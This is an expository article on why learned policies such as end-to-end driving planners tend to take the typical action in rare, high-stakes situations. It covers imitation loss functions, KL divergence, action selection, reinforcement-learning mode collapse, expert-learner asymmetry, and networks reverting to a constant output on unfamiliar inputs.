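# The tendency of learned policies to act typically in rare, high-stakes situations

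## Learned policies, typical actions and rare situations

Self-driving cars, robot arms and software agents often choose actions using a learned policy. A policy maps what a system observes to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Engineers usually obtain one by fitting a neural network to recordings of people or other experts at work. These recordings overwhelmingly show ordinary situations, and situations where a mistake would have severe consequences are often among the rarest. Researchers in robotics, driving and language modeling have therefore studied how learned policies act when something unusual happens, and whether they still take the action that suits the usual case.

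Suppose a self-driving car is following its lane through a town at 30 km/h. On nearly every such street in the recordings it learned from, the lane ahead was free or another car was moving along it, and the right thing to do was to keep going. This time a mattress lies across the lane, in plain view of the cameras and far enough away for the car to stop. If the car holds its lane and speed, as was right on those streets, it will hit the mattress.

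### How a driving policy learns, and how researchers test it

Imitation learning means training a policy on the actions of an expert. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, treats driving as a prediction problem. The data are pairs of a situation s and the action a that the expert took in it. Training adjusts the network to minimize the loss ℓ(π(s), a), averaged over all the pairs. Here π(s) is the policy's action, and ℓ measures how far it is from the expert's, for example by the squared difference. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* that this average weights every recorded situation equally. One second with a mattress on the road counts as much as one second of free road, and the data may contain a million times more free road.

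Many recent driving policies are end-to-end. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, uses the term for a system that takes in raw sensor data, such as camera images, and outputs a planned path or control commands. The whole system is differentiable, so training can adjust every part of it toward the final driving task. The older, modular design has separate components for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning, and the planner often follows hand-written rules. An engineer can give a modular car a rule to stop for any solid object in its lane, whereas an end-to-end car has to learn to do this from data.

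Suppose that the policy, given the images of the mattress, assigns a probability of 0.7 to holding speed, 0.2 to braking and 0.1 to swerving. Holding speed is the most probable action, or the mode of the distribution. The mean would be a blend of all three, a slight slowing with a slight drift to one side. Whether a policy acts near the mean or the mode depends on its loss function and on how it picks from the distribution. The typical action is the one that fits the ordinary version of the scene, in which the lane is free, and it need not be the mode. A policy that has learned to brake for obstacles will have braking as its mode in front of the mattress. The worry is about a policy whose mode stays at the typical action after the scene has changed.

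Researchers test such policies in two ways. In open-loop testing, the policy plans from recorded sensor data, but the plan is never carried out. Researchers usually score the plan by its distance from what the human driver did. Chen and colleagues note that this score penalizes good alternatives, such as merging a little later than the human did, and that the test doesn't show whether the car could recover after leaving the human's path. In closed-loop testing, which is mostly done in simulation, the policy's actions affect what it encounters next. *NeuroNCAP* (2024), for instance, renders camera images from a reconstruction of a recorded drive, has the planner produce a path from them, moves the simulated car with a simple model of vehicle motion, and repeats. The experimenter can take a car that was driving in the next lane and place it, stationary, in front of the simulated car, which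 closely resembles the mattress example. However, results from simulation may not carry over to the real world.

### What "rare" can mean

Driving researchers use the term "long tail" for the many types of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the risk. *Patronus* (2026), a proposal for a driving system aimed at such cases, mentions a truck that blocks the only open lane and a road worker who waves cars through a red light. For *WOD-E2E*, a dataset from the driverless-car company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic filter over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. It picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent, and human reviewers kept roughly 30 percent of those, or about 0.03 percent of the total. The mattress would fall under their category of foreign object debris, along with animals, furniture and large boxes.

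Liu and Feng (2024) object in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that people use the phrase "long tail" loosely and without a formal definition. The word "rare" is also imprecise because it covers at least three conditions that call for different explanations.

The mattress may appear in only a handful of the millions of training clips. The policy then has examples of the expert braking to copy, but they have very little weight in the average over the training data.

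The clips may also contain nothing like the scene, which makes it an out-of-distribution input. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case is not always difficult, even if it never came up during development. For example, a policy that has learned to stop for any bulky object will stop for a mattress even if it has never seen one. A policy's own errors can also take it out of distribution on an ordinary street. After a small steering error, the car is slightly off the line that human drivers took. The recordings contain little about how to drive from there, and, as *Patronus* describes, the errors compound.

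The remaining condition is a scene that looks familiar except for one decisive change. The planner in *PlanT 2.0* (2025), tested in the driving simulator CARLA, had learned to steer around a construction site in its own lane. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane, the planner steered around it anyway. When they put the site back but removed the cones behind the warning sign, the planner did not react to the obstacle at all. Its maneuver depended on the cones and hardly on whether anything blocked the lane. A detector that flags unfamiliar images might catch an object unlike anything in the training data, but it has much less evidence to use when almost the whole scene is familiar.

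### Rarity and stakes

A plastic bag drifting over the road may be as rare as a mattress, and very little hangs on what the car does about it. High stakes can also be routine. Ciftci and colleagues study robot arms, and in their cube-stacking task the moment when the gripper lines up with the cube occurs in every successful demonstration. A small error there can ruin the grasp, while an error of the same size earlier, during the reach, is often recoverable. They define the criticality of a situation as

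C(s) = max over δ of Q(s, a* + δ) − Q(s, a*),

where a* is the expert's action, δ is any error up to a fixed small size, and Q scores how badly the task tends to end after that action. If C(s) is close to zero, the situation is forgiving. Frequency appears nowhere in the formula.

Driving research uses different criteria to identify rare or high-stakes situations. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, include an unusual object in their long-tail collection only if it makes the car change its behavior, for example by braking, yielding or changing lanes. A mattress on the sidewalk would not qualify. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) treats safety criticality and semantic rarity as separate criteria for its test scenarios. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) counts a situation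 as safety-critical whenever the expert brakes suddenly or turns sharply. That is easy to compute, but it selects exactly the moments when the typical action is wrong. It leaves out high-stakes situations where the right action is to keep going, such as driving on a fast road with a truck close behind. A test built on this criterion would therefore miss a policy that brakes there for no reason.

### Three strengths of the claim

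The weakest version of the claim is that policies do worse in atypical cases. Comparing error rates across levels of rarity is enough to test this, and there is a theoretical reason to expect it. A network learns by adjusting its parameters in the direction given by a gradient, which it estimates from batches of examples. Liu and Feng define the rarity r of an event as −log₁₀ of its probability. They assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average and that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is rare. Under those assumptions, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 10^r times that of an estimate that uses only the rare examples. For events that make up 0.03 percent of the data, r is about 3.5 and the factor exceeds 3,000. Liu and Feng acknowledge that both assumptions are idealized. The theorem also does not predict what the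 car does when it fails to brake.

A stronger version of the claim is that the errors in atypical cases are default errors, meaning wrong actions that would have been right in the typical version of the situation. To find a default error, a tester has to compare the wrong action with the typical one. Collision counts do not include this comparison, and *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) observes that they cannot distinguish a policy that ignores a hazard from one that reacts too weakly or too late.

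Their own test is like the mattress example with a different object. They take a real driving scene and insert a pedestrian or a stationary car in the path the recorded car later drove, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. The same policy then plans for both versions. A plan counts as unchanged if the average distance between the two plans stays under a threshold, 5 cm at the strictest. The trajectory invariance rate is the share of plans that are unchanged. In the most extreme case, a driving policy called AutoVLA moved its plan by less than 5 cm on average in 34.9 percent of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian. The test is open-loop, so it would miss a car that begins to brake a few planning rounds later.

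An unchanged plan is a default error only if it is unsafe, and a changed plan may be no safer. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran seven planners on pairs of original and edited scenes and found three kinds of failure: plans that stayed close to the original and went straight into the hazard, plans that shifted in the wrong direction or not far enough, and plans that avoided the hazard but passed too close to it. Impromptu VLA, the planner whose paths shifted most on average, still entered the hazard zone in 78.9 percent of the scenes. Strictly, only the first kind of failure is a default error. Braking too weakly is a borderline case, and researchers who count it as a default should say so.

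Whether a mistake counts as a default error depends on which typical scene it is compared with. When the *PlanT 2.0* planner swerves for a construction site in the other lane, it makes a default error relative to the usual construction site, where steering around is right. When it fails to react to a construction site without cones, it makes a default error relative to a free lane, but not relative to the usual construction site. A tester who picks the reference scene after seeing the result can therefore make almost any mistake look like a default error. Edited pairs avoid this because the original scene fixes the reference in advance.

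Even then, if a car can only brake or carry on, every failure to brake is a default error by elimination, so a convincing test has to leave room for other mistakes. It also needs a count of the same errors in ordinary traffic. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) reports that an imitation-trained planner, in closed-loop simulation, kept driving where the human driver had stopped behind another vehicle. Stopping behind a vehicle is a routine part of driving, so these errors can occur outside rare situations too.

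The strongest version of the claim is that the pull toward the default grows as the case becomes more atypical. This is plausible because some networks revert toward a constant output as their inputs become more unusual. Testing it requires a graded measure of atypicality, and the obvious candidates do not measure it alone. Xu and colleagues had a language model score scenes for rarity from 0 to 100, but the instructions also mentioned complexity and risk. Huang and colleagues use a 1-to-10 scale that reserves its top score for scenes that are highly challenging or rare. If errors rise along scales like these, part of the rise comes from scoring harder scenes higher. Theodoridis and colleagues vary the time before impact from 0.5 to 2 seconds, which measures urgency rather than atypicality. A proper test would hold the right response and the available time fixed, vary the obstacle from a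 parked car to a mattress to something that resembles nothing in the training data, and record in what share of the errors at each step the policy took the default action.

### What else the car might do

A fair test of whether a learned policy acts typically in a rare situation must allow for other outcomes. The car might act erratically, veering toward the mattress or into the oncoming lane, like the plans that Luo and colleagues saw shift in the wrong direction. It might also be too cautious. Liu and Feng point out that a small error in predicting a jaywalker's path can produce a false alarm as well as a missed one. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, observers rode driverless taxis in Wuhan for two weeks and logged 452 abnormal events, of which 367 were emergency braking and 85 were disengagements of the automatic system. These counts don't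 show how much of the braking was excessive, and a taxi that drove on when it should have stopped fits neither category. Scoring can also fail to register excessive braking. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues have human raters deduct points for needless or overly conservative braking, though fewer than for a safety violation.

The car might also respond correctly. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that policies trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to odd pedestrian behavior, construction zones and emergency vehicles, even though no one programmed those responses. More than one response can be correct, since stopping short of the mattress and steering around it may both be fine. Luo and colleagues therefore define a set of acceptable responses for each task, and Huang and colleagues label alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe.

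When the car drives into the mattress at full speed, we know it has made the default error, but we don't yet know why. Its network may have failed to register the mattress, or may have registered it without changing the plan. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, about a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late.

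People hit things in the road too, so calling the failure peculiar to learned policies requires a human baseline. Liu and Feng remark that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, but that figure doesn't measure how often they keep going when they should stop. The recorded drives can't provide the baseline, because the human driver never saw the inserted object. Xu and colleagues' raters can't provide it either, because they watch the whole clip before they judge. Theodoridis and colleagues found that their measured safety gains barely changed when they left out scenes in which even braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision. But a person also needs time to notice the obstacle and reach the pedal, and half a second leaves very little for that. A fair comparison would put human drivers in a simulator with the same scenes and the same time to react, and count how many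 of them keep going.

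## How training objectives and action selection favor the typical action

A self-driving car may stay in its lane even when its network has detected a mattress there and its training went as planned. Whether it does depends partly on two engineering choices: the loss that the policy minimizes in training and the rule that turns its output into one action.

### Two loss functions and their optima

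When a policy outputs probabilities, behavior cloning usually minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions,

L(π) = −E[log π(a | s)],

where E is the average over the recorded pairs. When a policy outputs a single number, such as a sideways offset, engineers often use the squared error E[(π(s) − a)²] instead.

Suppose that in scenes the network cannot tell apart, experts went straight 97 percent of the time and swerved 2 meters to the left 3 percent of the time. The squared error is smallest at the mean, which is 0.03 × 2 m, or 6 cm to the left. A car trained to minimize squared error therefore moves only 6 cm and hits the obstacle the experts swerved to avoid.

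The log-likelihood loss is smallest when the policy's probabilities match the experts' frequencies, 0.97 for going straight and 0.03 for swerving, so the trained policy still gives swerving some probability. The car's action then depends on the selection rule. If it always takes the most probable action, it always goes straight. If it samples from the distribution, it swerves in a random 3 percent of scenes, whether or not they call for it, so it still goes straight in 97 percent of the scenes that need a swerve.

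These losses produce a default error only when the network cannot distinguish the two scenes, for example because it has too little capacity or lacks information that the expert had. If it can distinguish them, the best policy under either loss is to go straight on the clear road and swerve at the obstacle.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

People often call the pull toward the most common action "mode-seeking". Strictly, the term describes certain training objectives, and it comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Let p be the expert's distribution over actions and q the policy's. The divergence has two directions:

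forward KL: D(p‖q) = E_p[log p − log q]

reverse KL: D(q‖p) = E_q[log q − log p]

Forward KL averages over the expert's actions, so it heavily penalizes a policy that gives almost no probability to something the expert sometimes does. Reverse KL averages over the policy's actions, so it heavily penalizes a policy for taking actions the expert would almost never take, but penalizes it only slightly for leaving out one of the expert's rarer actions.

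Suppose an expert's actions follow a mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, one centered at 0 with 90 percent of the probability and one centered at 10 with the other 10 percent. If the policy must be a single Gaussian, forward KL is smallest when the policy's mean and variance match the expert's. The mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the variance is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 10. This policy puts about 23 percent of its probability between 3 and 7, where the expert acts about 0.1 percent of the time. A Gaussian fitted by reverse KL can instead match the peak at 0 and put almost no probability near 10.

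| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, variance 10 | 0.83 | 2.61 |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 4.67 | 0.11 |
| Mean 10, variance 1 | 44.7 | 2.30 |

Ordinary cloning minimizes the forward KL divergence from expert to policy. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that this divergence, averaged over the expert's situations, equals the negative log-likelihood plus a constant. The same holds for squared error, which is the log-likelihood loss for a Gaussian with fixed variance. Cloning is therefore not mode-seeking in the strict sense, and its loss penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to the expert's rare swerve.

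A limited model family can still bring the policy close to the typical action. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racecar driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A fixed-variance Gaussian policy cloned from this driver averages the two and drives into the obstacle. If the split were instead 97 to 3 between going straight and swerving, the average would be almost the same as going straight. Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL for the racecar because it commits the policy to one side and either side is safe, but that reasoning fails when the rarer action is the only correct one.

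The two directions also differ less as models become more flexible. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy with a separate probability for each of many discrete actions can reproduce both peaks under either direction. Many recent robot policies use generative models that can represent several peaks, so averaging is less of a concern for them.

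### Picking one action

Even if a trained policy still gives the swerve a 3 percent probability, the system may rarely or never choose it, depending on how it picks actions. Language models and some other policies have a temperature setting T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the 97-to-3 split becomes about 99.9 to 0.1. As T approaches zero, selection becomes greedy, so the system always takes the most probable action.

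*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger) measures how greedy selection affects a driving policy in the CARLA simulator. The expert always drove at one of four target speeds: 29 km/h normally, 18 at intersections, 7 near pedestrians and 0 to stop. TransFuser, an imitation-trained planner that predicts the car's future positions, used the whole range of speeds in between. When it was unsure whether a cyclist would cut in, it slowed partway, and in one example this let it stop in time.

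They then had a network assign a probability to each of the four speeds. When the car targeted the most probable speed, it had 1.25 collisions with other vehicles per kilometer. When it targeted the probability-weighted average of the four speeds, it had 0.83. The network was built the same way in both cases, so the selection rule accounts for most of the difference. If the network gives 80 percent to 29 km/h and 20 percent to stopping, choosing the most probable speed keeps the car at 29 km/h, while averaging slows it to about 23. Averaging helps here because a speed between "go" and "stop" is a cautious compromise, but averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right may steer the car into it. Jaeger and colleagues did not count how many of the extra collisions came from holding normal speed, so the result is consistent with a default error but does not establish one.

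### Reinforcement learning and narrower outputs

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and training makes those with a high reward more probable. Developers use it on language models after pretraining. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximizing reward alone unavoidably collapses the model into a degenerate distribution. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is the model before this stage. The objective becomes

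J(π) = E_π[R] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes J is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

and maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence D(π‖π*).

This objective is therefore mode-seeking, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the tendency of common reinforcement learning methods to concentrate on one solution to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues instead attribute it to π* itself. A large network can match π* closely, so if the trained policy has a single peak, this is probably because π* has one. The formula shows when π* has a single peak. The ratio of two actions' probabilities under π* is their ratio under π_ref multiplied by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward.

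If going straight and swerving earn the same reward, their ratio stays at 97 to 3, however weak the penalty. With β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of only 0.0035 for swerving makes the two equally likely, and an advantage of 0.1 makes swerving almost certain. The optimum therefore favors the action that earns more, unless the rewards are tied or nearly tied, in which case the typical action keeps its lead. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the right reward makes the optimum match a two-peaked target exactly. But the reward can help a driving policy only if training includes the mattress and the policy sometimes tries to avoid it.

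Ties are common because many tasks give every correct answer a reward of 1. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the model had favored from the start.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training can widen such a lead. In an idealized model without a penalty, the probabilities of two answers i and j change according to

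d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Say that two correct answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.2. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.8 and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, so the more common answer pulls further ahead although the two are equally good. The advantage shrinks as the wrong answers disappear, which slows the process without reversing it. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome to remove this effect. In a grid world with four equally good regions, their correction spread the policy over all four, while a standard method put most of its probability on one.

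In this account, the KL penalty counteracts the collapse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise reports that diversity keeps falling without the penalty and that the penalty preserves some of it. But the direction of the penalty may matter. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), models trained with a reverse-KL penalty produced one style of solution, while those trained with a forward-KL penalty produced several. Outside the training domain, the reverse-KL models solved only about 85 percent of the problems they could solve before.

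The reward can favor typical answers when it comes from human ratings. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters prefer familiar text. They model the reward as true quality plus α log π_ref(y), where α measures the bonus for typicality. From 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, they estimate α at 0.57 with one base model as π_ref and 0.65 with another. With this reward, the formula for π* raises π_ref to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are equal, the power is 2, and a 3 percent answer drops to about 0.1 percent, as it does when the temperature is halved.

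Measurements show that language models' outputs narrow strongly, and reinforcement learning is only part of the cause. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It gave A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it gave B, so it was using the instruction to identify the more probable answer. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.7 and 0.3.

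They also measured the total variation distance between requested and actual distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. For the open model OLMo-2, it was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which added the least. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45 with instruction tuning that involved no reinforcement learning from human feedback. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some combinations of model and dataset give outputs that are too diverse rather than too narrow.

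A policy that produces a narrow range of outputs does not necessarily choose the typical action when that action is wrong. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave language models logic puzzles with several valid solutions. Without added clues, each of three models gave its least frequent solution to six-solution puzzles in only 4 to 10 percent of its answers. When added clues ruled out every other solution, the models found the remaining one 95 to 100 percent of the time. A model can thus strongly prefer one answer when several are correct and still give a rare answer when the problem requires it. However, the prompt stated these clues explicitly, whereas a driving policy has to extract its clues from camera images.

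### How little rare cases weigh

A policy has to learn what such a clue means before it can respond to it, and minimizing the average loss does little to teach it. Suppose the rare cases make up 0.03 percent of the data, about the share of Waymo's driving logs included in WOD-E2E. A policy that gets all of them wrong and everything else right still has an accuracy of 99.97 percent.

The log-likelihood loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but not enough to make up for how seldom rare cases occur. If the policy gives the correct action a probability of 1 percent in each rare case, these cases add about 0.0014 to the average loss (a frequency of 0.0003 times a loss of 4.6 per case). Raising the probability of the correct action in ordinary scenes from 99 to 99.14 percent would reduce the average loss by about the same amount. Engineers can counter this by giving rare cases a larger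 weight in the loss.

When a network has too little capacity to learn everything in its data, rare cases are among the first it fails to learn. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified network that learns several tasks at once and has room for N features. The best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as the frequency of the task multiplied by how much of the task's variation the feature explains. A feature that explains 100 units of variation in 0.03 percent of cases has a utility of 0.03, so it ranks below one that explains 0.05 units in nearly every case. Harm affects a feature's utility only through the error that the loss measures.

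Their experiments also show how networks lose rare tasks. The researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, then reintroduced it in a single batch. Small networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it again as updates from common tasks overwrote it. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that those updates were weak, so what they learned about the rare task accumulated. When the researchers inserted new tasks into the pretraining data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones.

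The main counterargument is that large networks can simply memorize rare examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) supports this by proving, for a model of long-tailed data, that a learner must memorize labels to come close to the lowest possible error on new data. Rare types of example together make up a significant share of such data, so a learner that ignores them all has a higher error. The follow-up, *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), adds that a useful rare example can be statistically indistinguishable from an outlier or a mislabeled one, so a learner that memorizes the useful examples has to memorize some mistakes as well.

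Large networks can memorize data quickly. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others. The networks stored roughly 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, and larger ones needed fewer repetitions. When the researchers replaced all the sequences partway through training, the largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new ones after a single presentation. But by the end of training, the networks had forgotten the original set.

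A large policy therefore won't necessarily fail in situations that are rare in its training data. But repeating a memorized sequence is easier than recognizing a rare situation when the details change, such as a different mattress on a different street. Frequency also still matters for large models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that a language model's recall of facts depends on both its size and how often the topic occurs in the data.

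### When the likelier action costs more

Even a policy that has learned the correct probabilities can act badly if it always picks the most probable action. Suppose a car detects a dark shape on the road that has a 5 percent chance of being a solid obstacle. A collision has a loss of 1,000, and needless braking has a loss of 1. Proceeding is correct 95 percent of the time, but its expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, while that of braking is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

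If hitting an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, a policy should brake whenever the chance of an obstacle exceeds about 0.1 percent. A policy that acts on whichever case is more probable brakes only when that chance exceeds 50 percent. Between those thresholds, it proceeds when it should brake, even if its probabilities are accurate. A policy can also use these probabilities to stop or ask for help when its confidence is low, but that confidence threshold must reflect how bad each mistake would be.

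The example does not fully apply to imitation learning, because a cloned policy predicts what the expert does, not whether there is an obstacle. A careful human driver who was equally unsure about the dark shape would brake nearly every time, so the recordings would show braking in almost all such scenes, and braking would be the policy's most probable action. The data would already reflect how the expert weighed the consequences, except when the expert knew something that the policy cannot see.

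### Experts who see more than the learner

Such experts are common in simulation. Researchers often train driving policies on demonstrations from a program with direct access to the simulator's internal state, including the exact positions and speeds of all other road users. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian in 5 percent of otherwise identical scenes. The program correctly brakes in those scenes and drives on in the rest. The scenes look the same to a learner that has only camera images. Its best estimate under the log-likelihood loss is 95 percent "drive on" and 5 percent "brake". Greedy selection then always chooses "drive on", so the learner passes the van at full speed every time, although a human driver with the same view would slow down.

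*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) studies this mismatch in CARLA under the name learner-expert asymmetry. The hidden pedestrian is a case of visibility asymmetry. Another type is uncertainty asymmetry, where an expert that knows every speed exactly can pass other cars with very small margins, which is dangerous to copy from camera images. *LEAD* changes the expert to reduce both asymmetries. The expert no longer reacts to road users outside the learner's camera view, it slows down at night and in heavy rain, and it brakes for visible hazards nearby instead of relying on an exact prediction that they will cross its path. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the approaching vehicles as larger than they are.

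The researchers then trained the same policy twice, once on data from the old expert and once on an equal amount from the new one. They measured driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. With the new expert's data, the average score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 km each, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on the much shorter routes of Bench2Drive. The new expert drove no better than the old one, so the gain came from demonstrations that the learner could follow. Because the researchers made all the changes to the expert at once, the result does not show how much of the gain came from hidden road users and how much from wider safety margins.

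A third mismatch is that the expert has the full route, while the learner gets a single target point some distance ahead. When that point lay in the next lane, the policy steered straight for it and ignored obstacles in between, even in clear weather and light traffic. This is a default error in the sense used here, because heading for the target had nearly always been right in training. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues raised the Longest6 v2 score to 40.7 by changing how the network takes in the target point, and then to 42.1 by also supplying the previous and next points. The car also left its route more often, because it no longer steered back toward the target after drifting away.

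## What neural networks output on unfamiliar inputs

A driving policy outputs an action for every camera image, including images unlike any in its training data. Training does not directly constrain those outputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs of many networks moved toward a fixed value that did not depend on the input. This contrasts with the conventional view that networks behave erratically on such inputs and are often confidently wrong. If the fixed value amounts to ordinary driving, a car could be most likely to carry on as usual in the scenes least like its training data.

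### The optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues call the fixed value the optimal constant solution. It is the output that would minimize the average training loss if the network had to give the same answer to every input:

f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where the yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the loss. With squared error, the constant is the average label. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and the same thing as the log-likelihood loss of behavior cloning, it is the share of each label in the training data. They also tested a Gaussian loss, under which the network predicts a mean and a spread. The constant is then the mean and spread of all the labels together, which is usually much wider than the network's prediction for a familiar input.

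They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. They then tested each network on data that differed from its training set. For instance, a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photos had to classify sketches, and one trained on product photos of furniture had to classify clip art. Another was tested on skin images from patients in a different country.

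To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The score is the average probability the classifier gives the right answer on the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the constant fairly consistently across losses, architectures and kinds of shift.

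The score measures how easily the test data can be told apart from the training data, which doesn't always match how hard the test data are for the network. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set containing only one familiar type of training example would score high, although the network would handle it well. Each score also describes a whole dataset, so the trend doesn't show how far the output moves for a single image.

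### Why the outputs approach the constant

Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a learned bias that is the same for every input, and applies a nonlinear function. Kang and colleagues found that after training, the weights respond mainly to a few directions in the space of features, and the features of familiar inputs lie largely along those directions. The features of an unfamiliar input lie less along them, so multiplying by the weights gives a smaller result. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer, and by the last layers the biases largely determine the output.

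The researchers checked these steps on rotated handwritten digits and on small photos with added noise. With more rotation or noise, the weighted features in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of each feature vector lay along the main directions of the weights. They also computed the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, leaving only the biases. This output closely matched the optimal constant solution. They saw the same trends in a larger ImageNet network.

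The simpler explanation that all outputs shrink toward zero can't fully account for these results, because the networks with the Gaussian loss predicted a larger variance as the shift grew. For a classifier with equally common classes, shrinking outputs would produce equal probabilities, which are also the constant prediction.

The theoretical analysis covers the simplified case of a deep network that sorts inputs into two classes. Training favors weight matrices that respond almost entirely to one direction, so features outside that direction produce almost no output. If the network also has a bias in its last layer, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias approximates the constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set. This condition could easily fail in driving,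 because the scenes nearest the boundary between braking and carrying on may involve braking far more often than the average scene. The bias would then lean toward braking more than the constant does.

### From a constant output to an action

Under cross-entropy, the constant is a distribution over labels. The CIFAR-10 image dataset has ten equally common classes, so its constant gives each class 10 percent. Driving data are much less balanced. Suppose the drivers held their speed in 90 percent of the recorded moments, braked in 8 percent and swerved in 2 percent. When a policy reverts completely to the constant, it outputs these probabilities whatever is on the road. If it always selects the most probable action, the car holds its speed.

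This output also looks confident. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) proposes recognizing unfamiliar states by how spread out the policy's action distribution is, on the hypothesis that training narrows the distribution in familiar states. This could work when the constant output is 10 percent for each of ten options, but it could fail for the driving policy, which still gives one action 90 percent probability after reverting to its constant output.

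Kang and colleagues showed that a different loss can make the same tendency produce caution. In their selective-classification task, a system either names the class of an image or abstains. It earns +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of each option, and the system took the option with the highest prediction. On CIFAR-10, any given class is right for one image in ten, so the average reward for naming it is

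0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

A network that reverts to the constant therefore predicts −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, and the system abstains.

They compared the reward predictor with a standard classifier, which learns to predict the correct label. Abstaining is never the correct label in the classifier's training data, so its constant gives abstaining no probability. On four image datasets, the two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never did, and the gap in reward grew.

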